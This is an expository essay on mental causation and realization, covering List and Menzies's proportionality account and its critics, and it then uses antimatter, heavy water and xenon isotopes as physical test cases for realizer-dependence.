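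The proposal also makes the exclusion principle true. If M causes B, then M is enough for B, so its realizer N is not required for B and does not cause it. The monkey's intention would not cause the click in any of the three arrangements, because the click requires pattern N₁₁. One drawback is that Jäger has to exclude artificially disjunctive events, which requires some measure of how natural an event is. For example, redness necessitates the event "the target is red or has a worm on it", and if that event occurred without redness, Sophie would peck at the worm. Another is that his causes are very detailed. Redness alone is not enough for the pecking, since Sophie must be able to move, the target must be within reach and there must be enough light to see it.

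Kertész traces the assumption about nearest alternatives to a model of realization based on colour. Red is a *determinable* and crimson is one of its *determinates*, a more specific way of being red. A slight change from crimson usually gives another red, but Kertész argues that multiple realization does not work like this. He contends that without the colour model, List and Menzies have no viable argument that whenever a state is a cause, its realizer is not. They can't simply adopt the model, because they reject it. Crimson things are red by logical or metaphysical necessity, whereas on their view a neural state guarantees a mental state only in worlds with the same physical contents and laws as ours.

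The monkey's neurons fit the colour model fairly well, because many small changes in the timing of spikes don't change the average firing rate. The textbook cases of multiple realizability fit it badly, because if a person's C-fibres had not fired, the nearest alternative is presumably that the person feels no pain, not that the person has an octopus's nervous system. So the fact that octopuses feel pain is no reason to deny that C-fibre stimulation caused this person to wince. Kertész concludes that a mental state can still exclude its realizer as a cause, but that this happens less often than List and Menzies claim and that multiple realization is not enough for it. List and Menzies agree that each case is an empirical question, so the disagreement is partly about which cases are typical.

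### Causation as production

Kim would reject the procedure because he thinks a cause produces its effect. List and Menzies point out that he takes this notion of production from Elizabeth Anscombe, who treated it as primitive. They also argue that causation is better understood as difference-making, since randomized experiments test for difference-making and people use difference-makers to control outcomes. Kertész, otherwise a critic, agrees with them on this point.

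The lack of a definition of production is not a decisive objection, since List and Menzies also leave closeness largely undefined. A greater problem here is that production does not distinguish the monkey's reach from the device's click. On Kim's view, pattern N₁₁ produces both, and the intention, if it is distinct from N₁₁, produces neither. But if another pattern had realized the intention, the monkey would still have reached, while the device would not have clicked. Someone who accepts production can agree and use the same conditionals to describe this difference, but would not call it a difference between two kinds of causation.

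### Does every physical effect have a physical cause?

If the intention excludes its realizer as a cause, then the reach, a physical event, seems to have a mental cause and no physical one. That appears to violate causal closure. Bermúdez and Cahen (2015) argue in *Mental Causation and Exclusion* that Peter Menzies, who developed the account further in later papers, has three possible responses, none of them satisfactory.

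- **Give up closure.** Menzies accepted this for difference-making causes: "physical effects need not always have physical difference-making causes." Bermúdez and Cahen reply that closure is the main reason for being a physicalist at all. Kim had warned that without it physics might have to mention Cartesian souls.
- **Weaken closure** so that it requires only a *sufficient* physical event for each physical effect. Bermúdez and Cahen then ask what explains the reach. If the intention does, physics is explanatorily incomplete. If the firing pattern does, an event can be explained by something without which it would still have happened.
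- **Make all mental causes realization-sensitive**, so that their realizers are always causes too. Then no nearby world could contain the same mental cause with a different realizer and the same effect. Bermúdez and Cahen think this rules out the multiple realizability that made non-reductive physicalism attractive, such as one person realizing the same state differently at different times.

Weakening closure seems the best of these options. A soul that moved neurons would leave some physical events without sufficient physical antecedents, but an intention realized by firing neurons does not. The dilemma about explanation also assumes that the exact firing pattern is the only possible physical explanation. The average firing rate is physical too, and if it had been different, the monkey would presumably not have reached. This reply works only where some coarser physical property corresponds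 to the mental state. For pain in humans and octopuses, the only such property may be a long disjunction.

Marras and Yli-Vakkuri avoid the trilemma by keeping Woodward's condition, on which one suitable intervention is enough for causation. Suppose a mental state M causes B. Then some intervention removes M and thereby B. It must also remove M's actual realizer, since M would otherwise still be present. So some intervention on the realizer removes B, which means the realizer also causes B. Closure therefore still holds, and the exclusion principle is false.

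Bermúdez and Cahen's objection to the third option includes an argument against realization-sensitivity itself. They ask in what sense the nearby alternative realizers realize M at all, if mental states are defined by their causal roles and M's effect B is absent with every one of those realizers. The answer depends on whether causing B is part of the role that defines M. A state that doesn't trigger the device can still be an intention to reach, because triggering the device isn't part of what makes a state an intention to reach. If B were the reach itself, the objection would be serious, because a functionalist would have to explain how a state that didn't tend to produce the reach could still be that intention.

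### Does a true causal claim have to be proportional?

Many objections so far concern which worlds are close. McDonnell attacks the requirement that a cause contain no more detail than its effect needs. People say that drinking hemlock caused Socrates's death, that a dog's bark woke the baby, and that Suzy's rock broke the window. The requirement seems to make all three claims false, because another poison, another loud noise or a brick would have had the same effect. List and Menzies could answer that hemlock fails the absence condition only if some other poison was a close alternative. McDonnell replies that the original story doesn't specify that a scarlet target was a close alternative to the crimson one either.

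He adds a case of *pre-emption*, in which a backup cause would have produced the effect if the actual cause hadn't. Suzy throws the only rock at a window and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown it, Billy would have, and he never misses. Because the window would have broken without Suzy's throw, her throw fails the absence condition, while "a child's throw" meets both conditions. Yet Suzy's throw plainly caused the window to break. List and Menzies explicitly set aside pre-emption, so the case doesn't undermine their proofs, but their account doesn't yet describe causation in general.

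Sober and Shapiro (2012), in *Against proportionality*, argue that causal claims are contrastive. On those grounds, they reject two reasons for demanding proportionality: that causal statements without it are untrue, and that they are inappropriate to make. For example, Sophie pecked because her target was crimson rather than blue, but not because it was crimson rather than scarlet. Once the contrast is explicit, a general ban on extra detail seems unnecessary. List and Menzies also think that causal claims involve contrasts, but they always contrast a property with its absence, so they contrast crimson with "not crimson", which includes both scarlet and blue.

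Several critics would keep proportionality as a standard for explanations. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri give the example of gas pressure. A list of every molecule's position is a poor explanation of why a gas has a certain pressure, because nobody could use the list to change the pressure. Woodward (2021), in Chapter 8 of *Causation with a Human Face*, treats proportionality as a matter of degree and denies that a causal claim must satisfy it to be true. In *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, a reply to Christopher Hitchcock, he explains that proportionality concerns how fully a claim represents the dependencies relevant to the effect. On this view, "The scarlet colour caused the pecking" is true but inferior, because it leaves out how Sophie would respond to other reds.

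If this is right, List and Menzies's theorem shows which level gives the better explanation, and the realizer can be a cause even when the effect would still have occurred with a different realizer.

### Two other ways to say that the realizer doesn't matter

Philip Pettit and Frank Jackson's *program model* doesn't depend on closeness. In *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem*, Pettit says that a higher-level property *programs for* an effect if its actual realizer gives rise to a realizer of the effect and any other possible realizer would have done so too. The model is compatible with Kim's view of causation because the realizers produce the effect, but the higher-level property ensures that whichever realizer is present will produce it.

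Woodward's alternative is *conditional irrelevance*. A realizer is conditionally irrelevant to an effect if changing the higher-level state can change the effect, but changing the realizer while the higher-level state stays fixed does not. For a fixed amount of gas in equilibrium, the exact arrangement of the molecules is irrelevant to the pressure once the temperature and volume are given. Conditional irrelevance implies only that details of the realizer don't help predict the effect for someone who already knows the higher-level value, so the realizer may still be a cause.

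If the six-world model contains all the possible realizers, the tests compare as follows:

| Effect | Does the intention program for it? | Is the firing pattern conditionally irrelevant? | List and Menzies, arrangement A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | yes | yes | insensitive |
| Click | no | no | sensitive |
| Lamp | no | no | insensitive |

In the lamp example, List and Menzies's test requires only that N₁₂ preserve the effect, while the other two tests require every realizer to preserve it. Those two therefore fail exactly when an effect is realizer-dependent. Pettit defines a difference-maker as a property whose presence programs for the effect and whose absence programs for the effect's absence. This is stricter than List and Menzies's account, on which the intention makes a difference to the lamp in arrangement A.

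Programming alone may not be enough for causation. *Playing Pong with the Mind?* uses the computer game Pong to argue that the model implies causation where one event is intuitively a mere by-product. On the screen, a ball appears to bounce off a paddle, but the computer calculates the ball's path and the picture only displays it.

Both tests also need a limit on which realizers and circumstances to consider. The Caltech monkeys intended to reach while holding still, so the intention programs for a reach only if we consider just the circumstances in which nothing restrains the movement. A more remote realizer may change the surrounding conditions as well as the state it realizes. To decide whether the effect is then realizer-dependent, we must first decide whether those conditions belong to the realizer or to the background.

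## Copies that behave almost alike: antimatter and isotopes

An antimatter realizer would behave almost exactly like its ordinary counterpart if everything around it were also antimatter, but in ordinary air it would explode. Isotopes, atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons, are another kind of near-copy, and researchers can put them into living animals.

### Antiparticles and annihilation

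Every charged particle has an antiparticle with the same mass and the opposite charge. The electron's antiparticle is the positron, and the proton's is the antiproton. The neutron has no charge but still has a distinct antiparticle, the antineutron. The photon, the particle of light, is its own antiparticle. An antihydrogen atom is a positron bound to an antiproton, just as a hydrogen atom is an electron bound to a proton.

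CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, makes antiprotons at its Antimatter Factory. According to CERN's *ALPHA measures tiny energy gap in antimatter with improved precision*, a beam of high-energy protons strikes a block of metal and produces a shower of particles, including antiprotons. Experimenters cool the antiprotons, and the ALPHA collaboration merges them with positrons to make antihydrogen. Magnetic fields must then keep the anti-atoms away from the walls of the apparatus, because antimatter annihilates on contact with matter.

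In annihilation, a particle and its antiparticle disappear, and other particles carry off their energy. An electron and a positron usually become gamma rays. A proton and an antiproton usually become several short-lived particles called pions. ALPHA researchers use the pions' tracks to work out where an anti-atom hit the wall.

Einstein's formula E = mc² gives the energy released. If 1 g of antimatter annihilates completely with 1 g of matter, the total mass is 2 g:

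E = 0.002 kg × (2.998 × 10⁸ m/s)² ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁴ J

A kiloton of TNT releases 4.184 × 10¹² J, so this equals about 43 kilotons, nearly three times the Hiroshima bomb. This is an upper bound on the explosion, because some of the energy would escape in neutrinos, which pass through almost everything, and the first contact might blow the two lumps apart before they had fully annihilated.

Nobody has close to a gram of antimatter. CERN estimates that all the antimatter it has ever produced would power a light bulb for a few minutes, according to Live Science's *Physicists moved volatile antimatter by truck for the first time ever*. A 60-watt bulb uses 18,000 J in five minutes, which is one ten-billionth of the energy calculated above.

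### Charge, parity and time

Physicists compare matter and antimatter by means of three operations:

- **Charge conjugation (C)** replaces every particle with its antiparticle.
- **Parity (P)** replaces everything with its mirror image.
- **Time reversal (T)** reverses every motion, like a film that runs backwards.

The laws of physics are symmetrical under an operation if, whenever they allow a process, they also allow the transformed process at the same rate. Chemistry depends almost entirely on electromagnetism, which is symmetrical under charge conjugation (swapping particles and antiparticles), mirror reflection and time reversal. The electric force between two particles is proportional to the product of their charges, q₁q₂, which stays the same when both charges change sign. Antiparticles also have the same masses as their particles, so anticarbon should form the same bonds as carbon,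 with the same lengths and strengths. Antimatter proteins should fold, and antimatter neurons should fire, in the same way as their ordinary counterparts.

Until the 1950s, physicists assumed that every force respected parity, meaning that a mirror image of any apparatus would work in exactly the mirror-image way (Caltech, 1957). If so, no law of physics could define left or right. But the weak force, which causes some radioactive decays, turned out to violate parity. Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues aligned the spins of cobalt-60 nuclei in a magnetic field and found that the nuclei emitted more electrons opposite to their spin than along it. In a mirror image of the experiment, more electrons would come out along the spin, which does not happen with cobalt-60.

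Richard Feynman drew out the consequences in "Symmetry in Physical Laws", a lecture from the early 1960s. (The forum thread *Looking for a Feynman reference* traces the story to chapter 52 of the first volume of his *Lectures on Physics*.) Suppose we want to explain to an alien by radio which hand is the right one, and we can't point to anything we both see. Scientific American's *Galactic Challenge, Part II* notes that ten years earlier Feynman might have had to say that nobody knew how. After Wu's experiment, we can tell the alien to repeat it and define right and left by the direction in which most of the electrons come out. We can then agree to shake right hands when we meet.

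The plan goes wrong if the alien is made of antimatter. The weak force also violates charge conjugation, and the two violations almost exactly cancel, so antimatter behaves like the mirror image of matter. The alien does the experiment with anticobalt, gets the mirror-image result, and concludes that its left hand is the one we call right. Feynman therefore warned against shaking hands with an alien that holds out its left hand. In a similar story he told in a talk to Caltech alumni, an alien follows our instructions for building a model man. An alien made of ordinary matter puts the heart on the left, and one made of antimatter puts it on the right.

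In 1964, after Feynman's lecture, physicists discovered that the cancellation is not perfect. Particles called neutral kaons violate the combined symmetry CP, under which we replace every particle with its antiparticle and also take the mirror image. When long-lived neutral kaons decay into a pion, a neutrino and either an electron or a positron, a thousand such decays produce about three more positrons than electrons. We can therefore ask the alien whether the more common of these two particles is the kind that orbits the nuclei in its own atoms. For us the answer is no, because electrons orbit our nuclei. If the alien answers yes, it is made of antimatter.

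This difference hardly matters to a body. Kaons play no part in digestion or neural firing, and the known CP violation has no appreciable effect on chemistry. The weak force does act inside the body, because some of the body's potassium is radioactive. That potassium mostly emits electrons when it decays, whereas antipotassium would mostly emit positrons, which are as ordinary in an antimatter body as electrons are in ours.

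Physicists expect all three operations together to be an exact symmetry, known as CPT. *Precision spectroscopy of the hyperfine components of the 1S–2S transition in antihydrogen* (Baker, Bertsche and colleagues) states the theorem behind this: a local quantum field theory that obeys special relativity also respects CPT. It follows that a particle and its antiparticle have the same mass and lifetime, and that hydrogen and antihydrogen absorb exactly the same frequencies of light.

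Under the CPT theorem, the exact counterpart of an ordinary person is a mirror-image antimatter person with every motion reversed. The theorem does not imply that an antimatter person who lives forwards in time would live exactly as we do. For that we have to rely on C or CP symmetry, and both are only approximate. Physicists can therefore expect such a body to behave almost exactly like ours, but only if its air, food and floor are antimatter too. The light could be ordinary, since photons are their own antiparticles.

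### How closely antimatter matches matter

An atom absorbs only certain frequencies of light, which depend on the masses, charges and magnetic properties of its parts. If a positron differed from an electron in one of these properties, or an antiproton from a proton, antihydrogen would absorb slightly different frequencies from hydrogen.

Baker and colleagues (2025) used a laser to excite trapped antihydrogen from its lowest state, 1S, to a higher one, 2S. Many of the excited anti-atoms escaped from the trap and annihilated, so the team counted annihilations at each laser frequency to find which frequencies the anti-atoms absorbed. They accumulated about 1,670 anti-atoms over 11.5 hours and measured two lines of the spectrum in one day, whereas ALPHA had previously needed ten weeks of data for one line. The measured frequencies, about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ hertz, were within 2.3 kilohertz of the values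 calculated for hydrogen. The uncertainty was about 6 kilohertz, or two to three parts in a trillion.

A second measurement depends more on the antiproton. The positron and the antiproton are both tiny magnets, and their interaction splits antihydrogen's lowest energy level into closely spaced levels, separated by a gap called the hyperfine splitting. Akbari, de Araujo Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *Four ppm measurement of the antihydrogen ground-state hyperfine splitting*, measured this gap with about 24,000 anti-atoms in sixteen runs, eight at each of two magnetic field strengths.

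In a strong magnetic field, the lowest level of antihydrogen splits into four states, and the trap can hold anti-atoms in only two of them. Microwaves of the right frequency flip the positron's spin and move an anti-atom from a trappable state to an untrappable one, so it hits the wall and annihilates. The team raised the frequency in steps of 5 kilohertz until annihilations began, first for one trappable state and then for the other. The difference between the two starting frequencies gives the hyperfine splitting, which was 1,420,404.8 kilohertz, with a statistical uncertainty of 1.1 kilohertz and a systematic uncertainty of 5.6 kilohertz. The value for hydrogen is about 1,420,405.8 kilohertz.

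The new measurement of antihydrogen's hyperfine splitting is precise to four parts per million, compared with 400 for ALPHA's 2017 measurement. CERN Courier's *Antihydrogen toes the line* (2026) explains that the earlier experiment had only 11 to 14 trapped atoms in each of 22 runs. The antiproton's internal structure affects the splitting by about 40 parts per million, so the new measurement tests that structure as well as the antiproton's charge and mass. The result relies on the assumption that antihydrogen's energy levels vary with the magnetic field by the same formula as hydrogen's.

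The BASE collaboration, also at CERN, compares single protons and antiprotons in Penning traps, which hold charged particles with electric and magnetic fields. In 2022 BASE reported no difference between their charge-to-mass ratios at a precision of 16 parts in a trillion. According to PRISMA++'s *Antiproton storage and transport records achieved* (2026), BASE has measured the magnetic moment of each particle, its strength as a magnet, to 0.3 parts per billion for the proton and 1.6 for the antiproton. It found no difference there either. A technique BASE introduced in 2025 to control the spin of a single antiproton should improve the antiproton figure to about 0.1 parts per billion, according to *100 years of spin* (2026).

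The machinery at CERN disturbs the magnetic field too much for BASE to improve its measurements much further there. In March 2026 the collaboration therefore loaded 92 antiprotons into a portable trap and drove them about eight kilometres around the site by truck, without losing any. It kept antiprotons in the trap for more than a month. BASE next wants to take antiprotons to a quieter laboratory in Düsseldorf, a ten-hour journey, where it hopes to make its measurements at least a hundred times more precise.

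Gravity needed a separate test because CPT symmetry doesn't predict how an anti-apple would fall near the ordinary Earth. It implies only that an anti-apple would fall towards an anti-Earth just as an apple falls towards the Earth. Einstein's theory of gravity requires every object to fall at the same rate whatever it is made of, and physicists widely expected this to hold for antimatter. To check, ALPHA held antihydrogen in a vertical trap, gradually lowered the magnetic barriers at both ends and recorded whether the anti-atoms escaped at the top or the bottom. The anti-atoms fell downwards, and Science Times (2023) gives their acceleration as about 0.75 g, where g is the normal acceleration of a falling object. The uncertainty was roughly 0.2 g, so the result rules out antimatter falling upwards but isn't evidence that antimatter falls more slowly than matter.

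All these experiments use single particles or the simplest anti-atom. Baker and colleagues write that antihydrogen is the only anti-atom anyone has synthesized and studied in a laboratory. Collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider briefly create heavier antinuclei, and *First Measurement of A = 4 Hypernuclei and Antihypernuclei at the LHC* (ALICE Collaboration, 2025) reports some made of four particles. But an antinucleus has no chemistry without positrons around it. The next step from antihydrogen would be a molecular ion of two antiprotons and one positron. *On the potential for high-accuracy spectroscopy of H₂⁺ and H̅₂⁻* (2026) discusses how physicists could use this ion to test CPT symmetry, but the test is still only a proposal.

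Nobody has made antiwater or any other complex antimatter molecule, let alone an antimatter neuron. There is still a strong case that an antimatter brain would work like ours, because ordinary chemistry follows from the charges, masses and magnetic properties of particles, and these match very closely in every comparison so far. For an antimatter brain to work differently, antimatter would have to depart from known physics only in larger atoms or molecules.

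### Heavy water

An antimatter atom has the same mass as its ordinary counterpart, but its charged particles have opposite charges. Isotopes of an element have the same charges but different masses. Deuterium is hydrogen with an added neutron, which roughly doubles its mass. Its single electron behaves almost as it does in ordinary hydrogen, so deuterium forms the same compounds. Heavy water, D₂O, looks like ordinary water and has only slightly higher freezing and boiling points. According to *Heavy Water Reduces GFP Expression in Prokaryotic Cell-Free Assays*, it is 11% denser and 23% more viscous.

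But the difference in mass affects how fast reactions happen. A chemical bond vibrates even at absolute zero, and it has less vibrational energy when one of its atoms is heavier. A bond to deuterium therefore takes more energy to break than a bond to ordinary hydrogen, and reactions that break it are usually slower. *Emerging Role of Deuterium/Protium Disbalance in Cell Cycle and Apoptosis* explains that this effect is very small for most elements in living things and strongest for hydrogen, because the relative difference in mass between its isotopes is so large.

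A cell depends on thousands of reactions keeping pace with one another, so enough heavy water makes an animal ill. *The biological impact of deuterium and therapeutic potential of deuterium-depleted water* reviews the animal experiments. Mice, rats, dogs and fish can survive at a deuterium content of 25%, but they reproduce less well. Female mice whose drinking water was 25% heavy water carried fewer pregnancies close to term, and fewer of their newborns survived. Male mice with 20–34% deuterium in their serum became sterile. Fewer rats survived when heavy water replaced about 30% of their body water, and mice could not survive for long when it replaced more than 35%.

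Deuterium is not radioactive, so radiation does not explain its effects. By the end of the 1930s, researchers had reported more than 200 studies of deuterium's biological effects, according to *Stable isotopes*, and later work found harm that increased with the dose in several species.

If we describe an animal's state only as "having enough water", ordinary and heavy water are two possible realizers of that state, and the animal's survival is realizer-dependent. But survival is not realization-sensitive in List and Menzies's sense if the closest alternatives differ by only a few molecules. Natural water already contains a little deuterium, and a mouse with a few more molecules of heavy water would live just as long. Heavy water does harm only when it replaces much more of the ordinary water.

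### Xenon isotopes and anaesthesia

Xenon is a gas that hardly reacts with anything, yet it is a general anaesthetic. In a 2018 study, Li and colleagues gave four groups of mice four different isotopes of it. They measured the concentration at which a mouse placed on its back could no longer turn over within ten seconds. This loss of the "righting reflex" is a standard sign of unconsciousness in animals. *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia* gives the results, in which a higher concentration means a weaker anaesthetic:

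| Isotope | Nuclear spin | Concentration needed |
|---|---|---|
| Xenon-132 | 0 | 70% ± 4 |
| Xenon-134 | 0 | 72% ± 5 |
| Xenon-131 | 3/2 | 99% ± 5 |
| Xenon-129 | 1/2 | 105% ± 7 |

The two xenon isotopes with nuclear spin, which makes the nucleus a tiny magnet, were about 30% less potent than the two without it. Mass is unlikely to explain the difference, because xenon-131 and xenon-132 differ by less than 1% in mass but by 29 percentage points in the concentration needed. The isotopes also have the same electron shells, so ordinary chemistry doesn't obviously explain it either.

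One proposal involves radical pairs, which are pairs of molecules that each have an unpaired electron. How a pair reacts depends on how the spins of its two unpaired electrons are related. A nearby nucleus with spin can change that relation through the same kind of magnetic interaction that ALPHA measured in antihydrogen. *Magnetic field effects in biology* notes that xenon blocks the brain's NMDA receptor, and that the results in mice are consistent with xenon creating radical pairs. A model that fits four data points shows the explanation is possible, but it is not independent evidence that such pairs form in the brain.

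The finding also needs confirmation. The later papers that try to explain it rely on this one experiment, and *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, published six years afterwards, still qualified the difference with "if confirmed". The 105% figure is also puzzling, because no gas at normal pressure can be 105% xenon. The number must come from an extrapolation or refer to a higher pressure.

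If the result is correct, nuclear spin affects how well an anaesthetic works even when the chemistry is practically the same. But the difference appeared in the mice's behaviour. At a concentration between 72% and 99%, a typical mouse on xenon-132 would stay on its back while a typical mouse on xenon-131 would turn over, so the two isotopes leave the animals in functionally different states.

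## One event realized in matter or in antimatter: what causes what

A ball hitting a wall gives a sharper contrast than heavy water or the xenon isotopes, and it is simple enough that we can apply List and Menzies's definition to it step by step. The example is invented because philosophers seem to have made almost no use of antimatter in debates about realization.

Suppose a one-milligram ball flies across a vacuum chamber and hits a wall of ordinary matter. If the ball is steel, it bounces off and the wall stays intact. If it is antimatter, it annihilates with an equal mass of the wall. The annihilation can release as much energy as 43 tonnes of TNT and destroys the wall. Let M be the impact of a ball on the wall, N the impact of an antimatter ball, and B the destruction of the wall.

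The realizer of M is the event N, not the antimatter itself. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, point out that a realizer must belong to the same category as what it realizes, so properties realize properties and states realize states. Wilson and Craver (2006), in *Realization*, distinguish two questions that are easy to confuse here. The first is what material an entity consists of, as when people say that steel realizes a corkscrew, and the answer ignores how the material is organized. The second is what realizes a property or an activity, and the answer depends on how the parts are organized and what they do. "Antiprotons, antineutrons and positrons" answers the first question about the ball. The impact is something the ball does, so its realizer must also be an event.

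M must also be defined broadly enough for both balls to realize it. Pober and Schwitzgebel note that the more finely we specify a property, the fewer substrates it is likely to have. A corkscrew can be made of many materials, but "a corkscrew of moulded plastic in exactly this shape" can be made of only one. If M were "a ball hits the wall and bounces off", no antimatter ball could realize it, so M requires only that a ball reaches the wall at a certain speed.

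### Four verdicts on the ball

Four worlds are enough for the cases in which the actual ball is antimatter. An "arrangement" is the exact position and motion of every antiparticle in the ball.

| World | What hits the wall | The wall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | antimatter ball, arrangement 1 | destroyed |
| 2 | antimatter ball, arrangement 2 | destroyed |
| 3 | steel ball | intact |
| 4 | nothing | intact |

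A hypothetical laboratory fires only antimatter balls but keeps a steel one in reserve in case the antimatter is lost. Worlds 1 and 2 are then closest, world 3 is further out and world 4 is further still. The wall is destroyed in worlds 1 and 2, the closest worlds with an impact, and survives in world 4, the closest without one, so the impact causes the destruction. The closest world without an antimatter impact is 3, where a ball still hits the wall but the wall survives. So the antimatter impact also causes the destruction, and the causal relation between the impact and the destruction is realization-sensitive.

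The destruction has two causes here, but it is not overdetermined like the house fire with the match and the lightning. According to List and Menzies, overdetermination requires that the effect would still have occurred if only one of the causes had been present. Here an impact without antimatter would have left the wall standing, and an antimatter impact cannot occur without an impact.

Now suppose a technician reaches into a drawer with equal numbers of steel and antimatter balls and takes one without looking, and it happens to be antimatter. The technician could easily have taken a steel ball, so world 3 belongs in the innermost sphere with worlds 1 and 2. The wall survives in world 3, so the impact no longer meets the presence condition. The antimatter impact still meets both conditions, so it is the only one of the two that is a cause. This verdict depends on weak centring, as does the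 one on the pigeon that pecks only at crimson.

In the laboratory that fires only antimatter, the result also changes if we describe the realizer more finely, as the impact of a ball in arrangement 1. World 2 is now one of the closest worlds without this realizer. A ball hits the wall there and destroys it, so arrangement 1 does not cause the destruction. The impact does, and this causal relation is now realization-insensitive.

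The laboratory and the ball are the same in both verdicts, but the relation is sensitive if we take the realizer to be "an antimatter impact" and insensitive if we take it to be "an impact in arrangement 1". One event has realizers at many grains, so a claim that an effect is insensitive is incomplete until we say which realizer we mean. Here the insensitive verdict shows that the exact arrangement of the antiparticles was irrelevant, not that the ball's material was. With the drawer of mixed balls, neither the impact nor arrangement 1 causes the destruction, and the cause lies at the grain between them.

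The last verdict concerns a case in which the actual ball is steel, no antimatter is nearby, and the effect is a bounce. The realizer is the impact of a steel ball with its atoms in their exact actual arrangement. The impact causes the bounce, because the ball bounces in all the closest worlds with an impact and nothing bounces in the closest worlds without one. The relation is insensitive, because the ball would still have bounced if its atoms had been arranged slightly differently. But the bounce is also realizer-dependent, because there is a remote possible world in which the ball is antimatter and does not bounce.

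Here too, whether the relation is sensitive depends on how finely we describe the realizer. If we describe it as "an impact of a ball of ordinary matter", the only other possible impacts are impacts of antimatter balls, none of which produces a bounce. The relation is then sensitive, whether the closest alternative is an antimatter ball or no ball at all.

| What the laboratory does | Realizer | Effect | Causes | Relation between impact and effect |
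|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires only antimatter, with steel in reserve | antimatter impact | destruction | both | sensitive |
| Picks steel or antimatter at random | antimatter impact | destruction | realizer only | none |
| Fires only antimatter, with steel in reserve | impact in arrangement 1 | destruction | impact only | insensitive |
| Fires steel, with no antimatter nearby | impact in exact arrangement of atoms | bounce | impact only | insensitive |

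### Sensitive or dependent?

All four effects are realizer-dependent, because in every row an antimatter ball would destroy the wall and a steel ball would bounce. But only one relation is realization-sensitive, because sensitivity also depends on what else might easily have happened.

Someone who wants to protect the wall needs to know about realizer-dependence. Stopping the ball or replacing it with a steel one would save the wall in all three antimatter cases, but rearranging the antiparticles would not. These facts are the same for the random drawer and the laboratory with a steel ball in reserve, although the causes differ.

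Insensitivity across familiar materials is also weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. A person who has thrown balls of steel, brass, glass and rubber at walls might conclude that a ball's material makes no difference to whether it bounces. That conclusion is false for an antimatter ball, even though it is safe for the next brass one. List and Menzies describe sensitivity in terms of "small perturbations" in how the cause is realized, and replacing steel with antimatter is not small. So a psychologist who finds that a mental state has the same effect in many human brains has learned little about whether it would have that effect with a very different realizer.

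The verdicts about causes also depend on a contested account of causation. Jäger would require a cause to be both "required" and "enough" for its effect, which makes the antimatter impact the cause of the destruction in all three antimatter cases. The wall would have survived an impact without antimatter, so the antimatter is required and the mere impact is not enough. This answer is more stable than List and Menzies's. But the same reasoning seems to imply that a steel ball's impact does not cause its bounce under the description "a ball hits the wall". An antimatter ball, however remote a possibility, would not have bounced, so the cause would have to be "a ball of ordinary matter hits the wall". People who have never heard of antimatter would then be slightly wrong about why balls bounce. Whether the bounce is realizer-dependent does not depend on which account of causation is correct.

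Whether the ball destroys the wall also depends on what the wall is made of. If the wall were antimatter, the antimatter ball would bounce and the steel ball would destroy the wall. The destruction occurs when one is matter and the other is antimatter, so it depends on the ball's material alone only if we keep the wall fixed. When the cause is a mental state, we can also ask how its effects depend on its surroundings.

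### An antimatter person lifts a glass

Suppose an antimatter person living among antimatter things intends to lift a glass. If the symmetries between matter and antimatter hold as well for brains as they do for antihydrogen, everything should go as it does for us. Neurons fire, signals travel down the nerves to the arm, muscles contract, the fingers close and the glass rises.

Whether this person has the same mental state as an ordinary person who intends to lift a glass depends on the laws of nature and on what an intention is. The matching question about the ball was trivial, because an antimatter ball's hitting a wall is by definition a ball's hitting a wall, but no definition guarantees that a state of antimatter neurons is an intention.

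In *Functionalism and Materialism*, McGinn discusses a similar case without mentioning antimatter. He argues that C-fibres are defined by their function (transmitting sensations of pain), their structure (thin, with no insulating sheath) and their mechanism (releasing chemicals that bind to receptors). This definition doesn't specify what basic stuff they are made of, so aliens could have our kinds of cells made of "quorks not quarks". If he is right, an antimatter person has C-fibres, and even a philosopher who identifies pain with C-fibre firing can agree that this person feels pain. An antimatter person is a better example than McGinn's aliens in one respect. McGinn simply imagines that quorks would behave like quarks, but experiments and well-tested theory support the claim that antimatter would behave like matter.

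Antimatter seems to have been used directly in a debate about mental states only once, in an informal exchange on the discussion website The Philosophy Forum. The exchange concerns Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, an imaginary planet exactly like ours except that the liquid its inhabitants call "water" is another substance, XYZ, instead of H₂O. A contributor called Andrew4Handel objected that human bodies consist largely of water, so a twin whose body was full of XYZ could hardly have the same mental states as ours. Another contributor, noAxioms, suggested an antimatter Twin Earth, which would have identical chemistry and therefore identical mental states.

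This answers the objection about bodies, but many philosophers would not accept that *all* the mental states are identical. Putnam used Twin Earth to argue for externalism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, externalists hold that the contents of our thoughts depend partly on things in the external world, and internalists hold that they depend only on properties of our bodies. An externalist can say that someone who has only ever met antiwater has thoughts about antiwater, while ours are about water. Similarly, an antimatter person might intend to lift a kind of glass that no ordinary person has ever seen.

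To compare two realizers of one state, we therefore need a state that both people can have on either view. The intention to lift the drinking vessel on the table is such a state, because it leaves open what the vessel is made of.

### The same intention in our surroundings

In an ordinary kitchen, an antimatter person would annihilate with the air before forming any intentions. Suppose instead that the person is in a vacuum chamber, wearing an antimatter spacesuit filled with antimatter air so that the brain keeps working, and standing on an antimatter platform that magnets hold clear of the walls. An ordinary glass stands on an ordinary table within reach. The person intends to lift the glass, the muscles contract and the arm stretches out. When the glove touches the glass, they begin to annihilate, and the glass explodes.

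The muscle contractions do not depend on which kind of matter realizes the intention. They occur in the antimatter person at home, in the antimatter person in the chamber and in an ordinary person. Whether the glass rises does depend on it if the glass is ordinary matter. If the person and the glass are both antimatter, the difference disappears, as it did when the ball and the wall were both antimatter.

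The explosion has causes at the same levels as the wall's destruction. In the closest worlds where the person has the intention, the glass explodes, and without the intention the person would not have reached for it. So the intention causes the explosion. If the exact firing pattern had been slightly different but had still realized the intention, the glove would still have touched the glass, and the glass would still have exploded. The exact pattern is therefore not a cause, and the causal relation between the intention and the explosion is insensitive to such small differences in the firing pattern.

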